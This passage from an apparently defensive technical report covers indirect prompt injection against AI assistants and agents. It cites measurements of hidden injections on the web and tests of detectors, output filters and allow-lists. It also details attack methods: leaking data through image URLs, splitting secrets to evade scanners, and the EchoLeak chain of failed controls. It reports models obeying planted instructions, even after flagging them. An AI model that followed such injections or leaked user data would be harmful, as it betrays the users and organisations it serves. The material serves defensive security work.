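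Browsers do not display most of this material. Khodayari and colleagues reloaded the pages containing the 4,608 injections in page elements in January 2026 and examined how each injection was displayed. They classed 2,703 as concealed and 236 as visible. The rest had disappeared or were on pages that would not load. In total, they counted 13,483 injections, about 87%, as not visible to people.

Their test for concealment was fairly broad. It included any text with a contrast ratio below 4.5, the usual accessibility threshold, which some readable grey text on white fails to meet. It also included text outside the visible part of the window, some of which a reader might reach by scrolling. But even if every concealed element were readable, 70% of the injections would still be hidden in the other four locations.

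A bigger problem with the total is that many of these instructions never reach a model. Half of the total is in HTTP headers, which most extraction programs discard, so those instructions are dangerous only to applications that pass the server's whole response to the model.

The site's own operator had planted about 78% of the injections. Most of the others were in content that a platform hosts for someone else, such as job advertisements, and only 1.4% were in comments and other user posts. Khodayari and colleagues labelled the purposes as follows, sometimes giving one injection several labels:

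- disrupting the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense (8,894)
- protecting personal information or copyright (4,093)
- identifying bots (3,096)
- overriding instructions for no clear reason (2,632)
- promoting a product, page or person (1,521)
- stealing data (13)

Some employers add a line to a job advertisement telling any AI that writes an application to begin with a phrase that reveals an AI wrote it. The study classifies disruption as offensive and protection as defensive, but the two overlap. One website's notice, for example, tells models to return random numbers and then sets terms for anyone who trains on the site. A site owner who wants to keep scrapers out may consider nonsense output a fair deterrent.

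### Why the true number is higher

The search could find only wording that resembled its list. It would miss most injections in other languages, encoded text, polite requests that don't try to override earlier instructions, and anything inside an image. Common Crawl also lacks pages behind a login and most social media. A malicious site can show its injection only to AI agents and send an archive's crawler a clean page.

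*BrowseSafe++* gives some idea of how much a phrase search misses. It started with pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026 and that a classifier or a set of text patterns had marked as suspicious. Three models each judged every page twice, and 58,036 pages received at least four of the six votes, six times as many as the phrase search found in the archive. The counts are not directly comparable, because the agent's users chose which pages it read and because models rather than people judged them. In 24% of the finished benchmark's cases, the injection and the page had no language in common, and most often an English injection was on a page in another language.

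### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues next took 100 different injections from the collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received each page in four forms, making 5,200 runs in total. The last column below excludes failed runs.

| Form of the page | Compliance rate | Failed runs | Compliance in completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
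| Snapshot of the page as the browser renders it | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

The failures occurred because HTML and raw responses are long and exceeded some models' context windows. Excluding the failed runs barely narrows the gap, but this correction is probably too small. Small models failed most on long inputs and also followed the most injections in plain text (8%), so some of the failed runs might otherwise have been successful attacks.

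Khodayari and colleagues think HTML protects models because it preserves signs that the text was hidden. They may be right, and the small number of failures with snapshots offers some support. But an instruction makes up much less of a long HTML file than of a short text, and a snapshot may leave out some hidden elements. Converting a page to plain text normally removes comments and headers, so some of the 100 instructions may never have reached the model as plain text. If so, the compliance rate for those that did would be higher than 3.9%.

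The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, followed the planted instructions in only 5 of 800 runs. None of the models had tools, and most of the planted text was crude, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a carefully written attack on an agent would succeed.

Models mentioned an injection in 838 runs, and in six of those (about 0.7%) the model obeyed it anyway, for example by warning the user about the page and then switching to German as instructed. *BrowseSafe++* found that some models identified injections when asked to look for them but followed the same ones during a task. An application therefore can't treat a warning in the model's answer as proof that the injection failed.

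### Criminal use in 2026

In April 2026, Google published its own search of Common Crawl. The search used phrase matching, then Google's Gemini model, then human review. Most of the injections were pranks, search-engine marketing, guidance for AI summaries or attempts to deter AI agents, such as by sending them to a page that never finished loading. A few tried to steal data or delete the user's files, but they looked like experiments and did not use the more advanced methods researchers had published. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no counts, so the increase could amount to very few pages.

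Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, which appeared by early July, describes clearer cases of fraud. One site posed as the documentation for a Python library. It used structured data and text positioned off the screen to tell coding agents that they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error, and it accepted payment by card or cryptocurrency. A Zscaler executive told SC Media that the attackers may have chosen the low price to stay within agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts.

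Zscaler gave a test agent a payment tool with no spending limit and ran it with 26 models. Four paid, namely two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The site showed the same payment options to human visitors, and Zscaler does not report a test with the hidden text removed, so the visible page may have been enough to make some of the models pay. The attacker's wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site requested and do not show that any agent outside the test had paid.

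A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It contained hidden instructions for models to rank it as the official address. No model accepted the fake as official when it also had the real site to compare. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another.

Criminals also hide text in email. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a campaign that the security company Barracuda described on 7 October. The emails looked like internal messages and carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader. A hidden instruction could make the reader's assistant describe the message as genuine or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. The campaign's success rate is unknown, as is that of the invoice emails found later that month.

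A far larger set of emails contained a different kind of hidden text. Barracuda found more than a million phishing messages that used it to mislead AI-based security tools, according to *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting* (Underhill, 2026). Cyber Daily explains that the senders put invisible characters or words inside phrases such as "Your password expired" and added harmless stories or project notes to outweigh the suspicious wording. The added text contains no instructions, so it is not prompt injection, and a detector that looks for instructions would miss it.

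### Would deleting hidden content solve the problem?

If most planted instructions are hidden, an application could delete everything a person would not see. This would be a complete solution only if the model needs none of that hidden content, software can reliably identify it, and visible text is safe.

The model often needs content that people don't see. A shop may put its returns policy in a section that opens when a customer clicks on it. If the application deletes the closed section, the assistant may tell the customer that the shop has no returns policy. An image description may be the only information a text-only model receives about a chart. Browser agents also use ARIA labels, which describe what a button or menu does for people using screen readers. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) note in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* that OpenAI asks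 site owners to add these labels so that its ChatGPT Atlas browser can use their pages more reliably.

A rule for deleting hidden content also has to specify who the content is hidden from. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) defines hidden content relative to a chosen view, which may include assistive technology. Deleting image descriptions would leave a blind user's assistant with less information than the user has.

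Identifying hidden text is also unreliable. The prototype in *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) checks page elements mainly for transparency and tiny type, and does not yet compare a text's colour with its background. Khodayari and colleagues found only 20 injections that used transparency but 2,397 that used colour or low contrast, the most common method in their collection. A more complete checker would still have trouble telling attacks from legitimate hidden text, since web designers also put labels for screen readers in one-pixel boxes or off the edge of the screen. A program that edits only text also cannot remove faint lettering in an image, which *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) lists as hidden from investigators and their tools but visible to the model.

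The weakest assumption is that visible text is safe. Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, tested deletion on 6,200 pages written in the style of social media, about half with visible instructions and half with hidden ones. Four open models answered questions using retrieved pages, under a system prompt that told them not to follow instructions found there. The compliance rates were:

| Where the instruction was | No cleaning | Hidden markup removed | Unicode cleaned | All defences |
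|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden passages | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Off-screen text | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| ARIA labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |

Removing hidden markup cut compliance by more than half in the first three rows. It had almost no effect on compliance with instructions in ARIA labels, which the cleaning program probably kept, or in zero-width characters, which need a separate filter. In the last column, the model also had to cite a retrieved passage for every sentence of its answer. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 49% were plain instructions in the body of the page. Deleting hidden text would also leave the misleading text in Zscaler's payment page and the fake email thread that Ahmed reported, because people could see it.

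### The case for deleting some of it anyway

Deletion can be worthwhile even when it is incomplete. In Guo and Wei's test, removing hidden markup and cleaning the Unicode reduced the share of questions the system could answer by only about two percentage points, and removing the markup added about 31 milliseconds to a typical one-second response. On a sample of real web pages with hidden markup removed, the rate at which the system followed attackers' instructions rose from 12.0% to 15.8% when attackers adapted their wording, well below the 28.9% without any cleaning. The loss of useful answers might be greater on shop and help pages, which put more of their text in collapsed sections.

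Headers and comments are the easiest to delete, because few questions depend on them. They contain 56% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues counted, although many extraction programs already drop them. Deletion would also remove the filler in Barracuda's million emails before a classifier scored the text. The security tool should keep a copy of the hidden text, since a large amount of it is a reason to suspect a message.

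Attackers would respond to deletion by making their instructions visible. Readers and site owners might then notice them, but that would not help much when an agent browses unattended. Deletion also discards notices from site owners who don't want AI companies to use their work. Khodayari and colleagues argue for a standard, machine-readable way to state such wishes, which would mean site owners didn't need to put them in an injection.

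### Deleting or labelling

Instead of deleting hidden text, an application can pass it on labelled as invisible to the user. The assistant could then answer from the closed returns section and tell the customer where the information came from. Models complied more often on plain text than on HTML, which suggests that information about visibility may help them resist. This evidence is indirect because Khodayari and colleagues compared whole page formats, not the same text with and without a label. Guo and Wei tested only deletion.

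Like role tags, labels are weak because nothing enforces them. The six runs in which a model recognised an injection but still obeyed it suggest that labels alone are not enough. Showing the text to the user does not help much either because, as Chang and colleagues point out, a person who can see an instruction may still not understand or reject it.

Deletion is therefore better for text the task does not need, and labelling for text it might need:

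| Hidden content | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Headers and code comments | Delete, unless the task is about the code |
| Text concealed by colour, size or position | Delete and log, but keep recognised screen-reader labels |
| Closed page sections | Keep and label |
| Image descriptions and ARIA labels | Keep and label |
| Structured data | Keep only the fields the task needs, and compare them with the visible page |

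Image descriptions are currently a small risk on the web. Khodayari and colleagues found only one injection in an image element. But the 27.8% compliance rate in Guo and Wei's test suggests that attackers would find them useful if other hiding places stopped working.

Nikolić and colleagues sort content by who wrote it, so their system doesn't need to determine whether the content is visible. It replaces reviews, comments and other material the site owner can't vouch for with placeholders such as "user comment". If the agent needs information from a replaced review, it sends a question to a second model, which can reply only with a number, a date, yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list. These replies can't pass a planted instruction back to the agent, though the instruction could still make them wrong. None of the injections in their security test succeeded. On ten test websites, the agents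 completed about as many tasks as before, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost.

This protection assumes that the site owner is honest, but site operators themselves placed about 81% of the injections in the Common Crawl part of the web measurement. Nikolić and colleagues suggest using the system only on a list of trusted sites and using ordinary detectors elsewhere. Such a list would probably leave out most of the sites that Khodayari and colleagues identified, since injections were less common among the 10,000 most popular domains.

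## Classifiers that look for instructions in the input

An application cannot rely on a list of trusted sites for most of the web, so it has to assess outside text by its content. It usually does this with a text classifier, a small model that estimates whether a passage contains an injection. The classifier receives no information about whether a person could see the passage.

### How a classifier scores a passage

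Developers train a classifier on thousands of passages, each labeled as an injection or as harmless. The classifier then scores each new passage between 0 and 1, and the application flags the passage if its score reaches a threshold. Suppose a blunt injection scores 0.95, a politely worded one 0.40, a tutorial on prompt injection 0.80 and a recipe 0.02. A threshold of 0.5 catches the blunt injection, misses the polite one and flags the tutorial. Raising the threshold to 0.9 lets the tutorial through but still misses the polite injection. Lowering it to 0.3 catches both injections but still flags the tutorial. No threshold sorts all four correctly, because the harmless tutorial scores higher than the polite injection.

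To compare classifiers fairly, researchers often set each one's threshold so that it flags 1% of harmless inputs, then report its recall.

Long documents can exceed a classifier's input limit. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, for example, reads at most 512 tokens at a time, according to Groq's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*. An application can split a longer document into segments and use the highest score, but each segment adds another chance of a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of segments and its errors are independent, it will flag a harmless 40-segment document 33% of the time. Some other detectors cut off the end of a long input, so an instruction placed there would reach the model without being scanned.

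### Prompt Guard 2 and Prompt Shields

Prompt Guard 2 is free to download and comes in two sizes. According to Meta's *Prompt Guard*, the larger model was trained on attacks in English and other languages, while the smaller one suits English-only applications with little computing power. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* reports that, at a 1% false-positive rate, recall is 97.5% for the larger model, 88.7% for the smaller one and 21.2% for the original Prompt Guard. The larger model takes 92 milliseconds per input and the smaller one takes 19.

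The test set behind the 97.5% is proprietary, as DeepLearning.AI's *Cybersecurity for Agents* points out, and other researchers have measured much lower recall. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), the larger version caught only 13.6% of injections at its default threshold. It also flagged just 0.08% of harmless inputs, which leaves room to lower the threshold and catch more injections. Results also vary between test sets. Mozilla.ai's *Prompt Guard* lists a recall of 97% on one public collection of attacks and an F1 score of only 0.24 on another.

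Microsoft sells a similar service, Prompt Shields, which checks both users' prompts and outside documents. Microsoft trains it on known attack techniques in several languages and updates it as new techniques appear. Microsoft's *Enhance AI security with Azure Prompt Shields and Azure AI Content Safety* says the service's awareness of context reduces false positives, but it gives no error rates, so a buyer would need to measure them.

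Such a service has little information about whether readers can see the text it checks, as a sample result published by Microsoft shows. Given a two-line plain-text document, the service rates the second line's risk as "high" and describes the line as a "hidden instruction". Nothing in the request indicates whether a reader could see that line, so "hidden" can only be a guess based on the wording.

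### A comparison on agents' own inputs

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 detectors on the kind of text an agent receives from its tools. Two test sets came from simulated work in AgentDojo, which covers tasks such as banking and email, and τ-bench, which covers customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task with and without planted text, and counted an output as injected if it differed from the clean run. A third set, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and programming answers with planted instructions.

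The table shows six of the detectors. A task counts as blocked if the detector flags any of its harmless outputs at the default threshold. The last three columns give recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo tasks blocked | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 82% | 100% | 38% |
| Wolf Defender | 3% | 74% | 91% | 4% |
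| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 2% | 69% | 58% | 10% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 0% | 61% | 61% | 32% |
| Prismor | 18% | 72% | 15% | 4% |
| PIGuard | 60% | 2% | 53% | 95% |

PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA but nearly useless on AgentDojo. In one banking task, it gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a message confirming a password change. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, though not the attacks used in this test.

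Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training data. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attacks planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts. When the attacks appeared inside τ-bench's records, PIGuard caught 52% of outputs containing those 53 attacks and 56% of outputs containing the other nine. Nine attacks are few for a comparison, and only two of the 15 detectors have enough published training data to audit, but Liu's explanation fits the rest of the results.

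False-positive rates were much more consistent between the two agent tests than recall was. They are also easy to measure, because a company can run a detector on its own harmless tool outputs without writing any attacks. How an application presents those outputs can matter as much as the choice of detector. The detector Sheltron flagged 86% of harmless τ-bench outputs when their source was given as "other", but only 4% when they were labelled as tool results.

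Most detectors missed instructions to do an unrelated but harmless task. The best detector other than PIGuard caught 39% of these in BIPIA. Sinha and Chavan found that planted numbers give a text classifier even less evidence of an attack. Scores on fixed test sets also overstate how well detectors protect against attackers who adapt.

### False alarms on text about prompt injection

A security team's documents are among the hardest inputs for these detectors to classify. For *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) collected 1,472 harmless prompts about topics such as security, system prompts and model behaviour. Their best classifier had an F1 score of 0.988 on ordinary test data, but it flagged 31% of the 872 harmless prompts that came from public collections. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 15% of all 1,472 harmless prompts and caught only 37% of the attacks in the ordinary test data. A simple keyword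 filter caught 3.5% of those attacks and still flagged 23% of the harmless prompts.

Changing the threshold helped little, because the classifiers often gave harmless prompts high scores. In one training run of the best classifier, 32% of the harmless prompts scored 0.9 or higher. None of the three classifiers that Shire and Kim trained could keep an F1 score of at least 0.95 while flagging fewer than 10% of the prompts from public collections. Shire and Kim had selected the prompts by topic, so a company whose staff rarely discuss security should see fewer false alarms.

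Individual words can cause many of the false alarms. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026), adding one word common in attacks raised refusals of harmless text by 40–50%. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the false-positive rate of a guard model called Granite rose from 1.8% with one such word to 10.6% with three. The paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, raised no false alarms on the same prompts, so classifiers can avoid this weakness.

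Giving the classifier more context may help. "Delete all previous output" is normal in a disk utility's manual but suspicious in a news article. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, trained a detector to read the user's question along with the retrieved text. The test used 120 pairs of passages, each pair sharing a sentence that was harmless in one passage and malicious in the other. The detector judged both passages correctly in 75% of pairs, compared with 54% for a public classifier and 17.5% for a keyword filter. But a larger model that rechecked the labels disagreed with at least one label in roughly half the pairs, so the correct answers are debatable.

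The detector still can't determine from the user's question whether the sentence was visible. An application can supply that information separately by comparing the page with its extracted text.

### Spotlighting

Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can tell it from instructions. The system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to obey anything marked that way. Microsoft describes three versions, shown here on a harmless sentence from a council website:

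| Version | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Delimiting: a random marker before and after the text | `K7Q2 The bins are collected every Tuesday. K7Q2` |
| Datamarking: a special character between the words | `The^bins^are^collected^every^Tuesday.` |
| Encoding: a standard code that the model can read | `Gur ovaf ner pbyyrpgrq rirel Ghrfqnl.` |

The last row uses ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Encoding separates outside text from instructions most clearly, but a model that decodes the text badly will also answer badly. Delimiting is the easiest to add, but it marks only the start and end of a passage that may be thousands of words long.

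In Microsoft's 2024 experiments with GPT models, spotlighting reduced the success rate of indirect injections from over 50% to below 2%. *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026) also reports encouraging results for delimiters, in a test where models classified news articles containing planted notes. A short warning that the article was untrusted reduced the effect of one kind of note but did not stop another. With delimiters and rules, three texts written to defeat the delimiters each succeeded in at most 3 of 95 trials on Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash. However, the models could only choose a label, so the result is weak evidence about agents that can send email.

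Spotlighting suits hidden channels because it marks all outside text, visible or not. The application has to mark image descriptions, metadata and tool results as well as the main text. It should run any text classifier before encoding the text, since the classifier may not be able to read the encoded version. Like role tags, the marks work only if the model has learned to take them into account.

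### Attention Tracker

Other detectors monitor the model as it processes the input. When a model produces a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, that determines how strongly that token affects the result. Components called heads each calculate their own set of these weights in parallel. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) found in *Attention Tracker* that during an injection, some heads shift attention from the original instruction to the planted one.

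To find those heads, they gave the model 30 harmless sentences, then the same sentences with a simple injection added. For each head they measured the share of attention on the original instruction. They kept a head if:

mean without injection − 4 × standard deviation > mean with injection + 4 × standard deviation

For example, suppose a head's average share is 0.60 without an injection and 0.25 with one, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04. Four standard deviations below the first average is 0.48, which is still above 0.41, four standard deviations above the second, so the head qualifies. Only about 0.3% of heads in Llama 3 8B qualified. The detector averages the shares for these heads into a focus score and flags an input whose score falls below a threshold.

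Hung and colleagues report results as AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random injection as more suspicious than a random harmless input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Attention Tracker scored 0.97 to 1.00 on two sets of fairly short prompts with five models.

Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, repeated the test with the same models on agent tasks. The average AUROC was again 0.97 on short prompts but only 0.57 on AgentDojo. In one model, about 42% of heads attended more to the user's instruction during an AgentDojo attack, and Attention Tracker's selection rule discards such heads. Their alternative, AttnDA, uses every head and gives more weight to those that best separate attacks from harmless inputs. It reached 0.94 on AgentDojo after training on AgentDojo examples, but only 0.62 after training on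 the original synthetic sentences. The AgentDojo sample had just 51 cases, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between short prompts and agent tasks is large.

A classifier trained on the model's internal activity also performed poorly on unfamiliar data. Its average AUROC was 0.58 when Kawasaki and Lee trained it on one dataset and tested it on another. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) is more optimistic about detecting attacks from internal activity. Such monitors may well work for a company that can train them on its own agent's data.

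Like the image defence AVERT, these methods need access to the model's internals. The monitoring also adds overhead, although Hung and colleagues describe it as negligible. Storing the attention weights raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for an input of 2,048 tokens, though Kawasaki and Lee think better software could reduce this.

### Embedding drift

*Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares the embedding of a suspicious text with that of a clean version. The drift is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so two texts with the same meaning score close to 0. The test emails came from a public contest to attack an email assistant, and GPT-3.5 wrote a clean version of each. On 51,603 pairs, recall ranged from 82% to 95% depending on the embedding model, with reported false-positive rates of 1.7% to 5.5%. These false-positive rates do not match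 the paper's accuracy figures, which imply 0.3% to 4.1%.

The bigger difficulty is that an email assistant has no clean version of an incoming message. If it had one, it could read that instead. Having a language model write a clean version of every email would add cost and delay, and the email could mislead that model too.

In four of the paper's five examples, the supposedly clean rewrite still asks for the email the attacker wanted. The rewriting removed only features such as exclamation marks or fake system tags, so the detector may have learned to recognise an attack's style more than its request. Its threshold is also based on about half of all inputs being attacks, a share far too high for an ordinary inbox.

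Hidden text is the only case with a natural clean version, which is the text a person can see. An application could measure how far the embedding of the extracted text drifts from that of the visible text. Sekar and colleagues did not test this, and one planted sentence might barely change the embedding of a long document. Comparing the words directly, as PhantomLint does, is more likely to find the planted sentence.

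### Choosing a threshold and a response

A company can set a threshold by running the detector on a sample of its own harmless inputs and choosing the score that only 1% of them exceed. It should then check the false alarm rate on a fresh sample. With 10 false alarms in 1,000 inputs, the true rate could still be between about 0.5% and 1.8%.

The right threshold also depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If a wrongly blocked document costs £1 of staff time and a missed attack costs £200, blocking is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 1 in 201. The company would have to estimate what fraction of inputs at each score are real attacks, because a score of 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance. This is difficult when attacks are rare.

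In *RAISED* (2026), an agent runs Prompt Guard 2 on each tool response and replaces any flagged response with a notice that data was omitted. This is simple, but if one email in a list of 50 triggers the detector, the agent loses all 50. An attacker could use this to stop an assistant from reading an inbox. Checking each email separately and removing only the flagged ones would limit the damage.

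Combining the classifier's verdict with visibility gives a more useful set of responses:

| Classifier | Could the reader see the text? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | No | Remove the passage, alert the security team and pause any action that sends data or spends money |
| Flagged | Yes | Keep the passage with a warning if the assistant can only answer; otherwise ask the user before acting |
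| Not flagged | No | Delete or label it according to the type of hidden content |
| Not flagged | Yes | Continue, with spotlighting |

Blocking the whole document makes sense when the task is sensitive and can wait, such as changing a supplier's bank details. A warning is useful only if someone will read it, so an unattended agent should stop instead.

### Logging and reviewing alarms

The log should keep the original file, the text the classifier checked and the text the model received. Thienpreecha and Subramanian explain that extraction can discard the evidence that an instruction was hidden, which is why the original is needed. Each entry should also include the score, the threshold and the classifier's version. Recording scores for unflagged inputs lets the team calculate how many more alarms a lower threshold would have raised. The log will contain private emails and documents, so the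 company should restrict access and delete old entries.

Since real injections are rare, most alarms will be false, as the calculation for PDFs showed. Reviewers can work faster if the software groups near-identical alarms and shows the flagged passage beside an image of the page. Microsoft's Defender portal can link a Prompt Shields alert to other signs of the same attack. A random sample of unflagged inputs is also worth checking, though it will contain few attacks unless they are common.

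Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* suggests using alarms to find examples for further training. This can backfire if most of the attacks come from one kind of source. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, further training raised Prompt Guard 2's recall for attacks planted in Wikipedia text, but its false-positive rate on Wikipedia text rose from 0% to 47%. The rate stayed at or below 3% on every other source. The team should therefore test each retrained version on harmless text from every source the application reads, and keep the old version until the new one passes.

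## Filtering what the model sends out

Input classifiers miss some injections, so an application also needs to check what the model produces. The check has to cover more than the displayed answer, because a model can leak private data in a web address that the user never looks at or in a tool call that never appears on the screen.

### How an answer leaks data

A web address can carry data. The browser sends everything in the address except the fragment to the site, and the site's server usually logs it. Suppose an employee asks an assistant about a contract, and one of the documents it retrieves contains an injection. The model follows the injection and adds a link called "Contract details" to its answer. The link leads to the attacker's site and has the agreed price encoded in its address. If the employee clicks it, the attacker can read the price in the server's log.

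An image can leak data without a click, because chat interfaces usually turn the model's Markdown into a formatted page and the browser requests each image as soon as the page is displayed. The employee may notice only a broken picture. Ordinary links can have the same effect in Slack and Telegram, which fetch a linked page to show a preview. The security company PromptArmor reports that OpenClaw, an agent that people can use through Telegram, was exposed to this by default.

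An agent that can make web requests can leak data without putting a link or an image in its answer. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) placed a made-up secret in an agent's prompt, then asked the agent to summarise web pages containing an injection. The agent sent a request to the attacker's server in 88% of 480 runs. In 95% of those cases the displayed answer looked harmless, so a filter on that answer would have had nothing to find. That finding matters more here than the 88%, which is a poor guide to commercial products because the team used one small model with few protective instructions.

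Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes the same gap in Gemini. Google had restricted links and images in Gemini's answers so heavily that Tenable's researchers looked for a leak through its tools instead. According to Microsoft, an attacker can learn one bit of information just by observing whether an agent calls a tool. An application therefore has to check tool calls as well as answers.

### Removing or rewriting links and images

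The most direct control is to search the answer for links and images before the user receives it. The application can delete an external image, show a link's full address as plain text, or show a warning page before opening a link. Tenable found that Gemini routed links through a google.com address.

Such a filter finds only the link formats its programmers thought of. Markdown has several ways to write a link, and if the display program recognises one that the filter does not, the link gets through. It is safer to use one program to both filter and display the output, and to let it display only approved elements, such as headings, lists and checked links. Anything else then appears as plain text. In a messaging app, the developer also has to turn off link previews, because the app may convert a plain address back into a link.

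### Allowing only listed destinations

An application can also check the addresses in links, images and tool calls against a single list of approved sites.

Lan and colleagues tested this in 30 runs. The agent tried to contact the attacker in every run, and the list blocked every request. Instructions in the system prompt not to obey web content still let 67% of attacks through, and putting tags around the content made no difference. However, the test was easy because the team deliberately chose an attacker's address that was clearly not on the list.

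An attacker would look for a way to send data out through an approved site. Many sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so the application has to check every address in the chain, not just the first. An attacker might also break into an approved site, or find a page on it that stores whatever it receives.

### Content security policy

A content security policy (CSP) is a set of rules that a website sends to the browser along with a page. One rule can list the domains from which the page may load images. The browser enforces this rule regardless of what the model wrote, so a CSP can block an image that the application's own filter missed. Microsoft used a CSP in May 2023 to fix a data leak through images in Bing Chat, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*.

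A CSP for images does not stop a user from clicking a link, and it has no effect on requests that the application's servers make. It also checks where a request is going but not the data after the question mark in the address, so it allows a request carrying a password if the request goes to an approved domain.

Willison (2026) describes how this went wrong at Superhuman, which makes an AI email assistant. Its policy allowed images from docs.google.com, a domain that also hosts Google Forms, and a form can save data contained in a requested URL. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, an injection in one message made the assistant submit the contents of dozens of others to the attacker's form. Superhuman fixed the flaw. Before adding a domain to such a list, a developer needs to check whether an outsider could read data sent there, even if the domain's owner is reputable.

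### Scanning for secrets and planted markers

Companies have long scanned outgoing email for card numbers, passwords and other sensitive data, and an application can do the same with a model's answers and tool calls. A scanner looks for known formats, exact matches to stored values, or strings that look random. Scanners usually measure randomness as entropy, which is higher when a string contains many different characters in similar proportions.

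Lan and colleagues report that no data escaped when they used either a keyword filter or an entropy check, but this is weak evidence for both. The agent made no attempts to leak data with the entropy check on, so the check blocked nothing. They suggest that the model avoided random-looking values because it was being monitored, but do not explain how it could have detected the monitoring. The check flagged values longer than ten characters with an entropy above 4 bits per character, so it would have missed the sample key printed in the paper, which has an entropy of about 3.85. That key was easier for the keyword filter to catch because it contains two of the words on the filter's list.

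Splitting a secret defeats many scanners. When the injection told the agent to send the secret in four pieces, each piece was only four characters long, so its entropy could not exceed 2 bits. The extra steps made the attack less reliable, though. The agent sent something to the attacker in 77% of runs, compared with 99% when it sent the secret whole. To catch split secrets, a scanner has to combine the requests from a whole session before searching them.

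A planted marker is a random string that a developer puts in text that should stay private, such as the system prompt or a decoy document. If the string appears in an answer or a request, something has leaked. False alarms are very rare because nobody would type such a string by chance. But the marker reveals a leak only if the model copies the exact string, so it would miss an injection that extracts only one customer's address. Scanning the output also fails if the model translates, summarises or encodes the data, and it cannot detect someone copying stored embeddings straight from a database.

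### Removing invisible characters from the answer

Invisible characters can carry data out of an application as well as instructions into it. In the 2024 Copilot flaw, they hid personal data in a link from the user. The rules for cleaning input, including the exceptions for flags, emojis and Persian spelling, also work for output.

As with input, the application should clean output before running the other checks, so that a zero-width character can't hide a card number from a scanner. It should also clean text that the user might copy elsewhere, since an invisible instruction in an answer could end up in a document that another assistant reads. Cleaning doesn't remove private data written in ordinary characters.

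### Asking the user

The last control is to ask the user to approve an action. For example, Gemini may ask before it deletes a calendar event, and Copilot in Outlook can draft an email but leaves sending it to the user.

Approval works best when the user can judge the request. Most people can tell whether they meant to delete Saturday's appointments, but few can tell whether a long web address contains their data. Lan and colleagues point out that an injection can also present its request as a routine connection test. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a confirmation request that is easier to judge. If ChatGPT is about to send something it learned in the conversation to an outside site, the application either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way.

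### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Labs found it in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and Microsoft and Aim Labs both published details on 11 June. Microsoft said no customers had been affected.

The attacker only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot about an ordinary work topic, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. The email's instructions made the model pick out the most sensitive item it had been given and put it in an image URL. The browser then requested the image, which sent the data to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

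Copilot had several defences against this. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, and Aim Labs' own report, Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explain how each one failed:

| Control | What it was meant to stop | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Injections reaching the model | The email read like a request to the employee and never mentioned AI |
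| Link filter | Links to outside sites | It did not recognise one of Markdown's less common formats |
| Image filter | Images from outside sites | It had the same gap as the link filter |
| Content security policy | Browser requests for images on unapproved domains | An approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch any address it was given |
| Source references | Answers that hide where they came from | The email asked its reader not to mention it |

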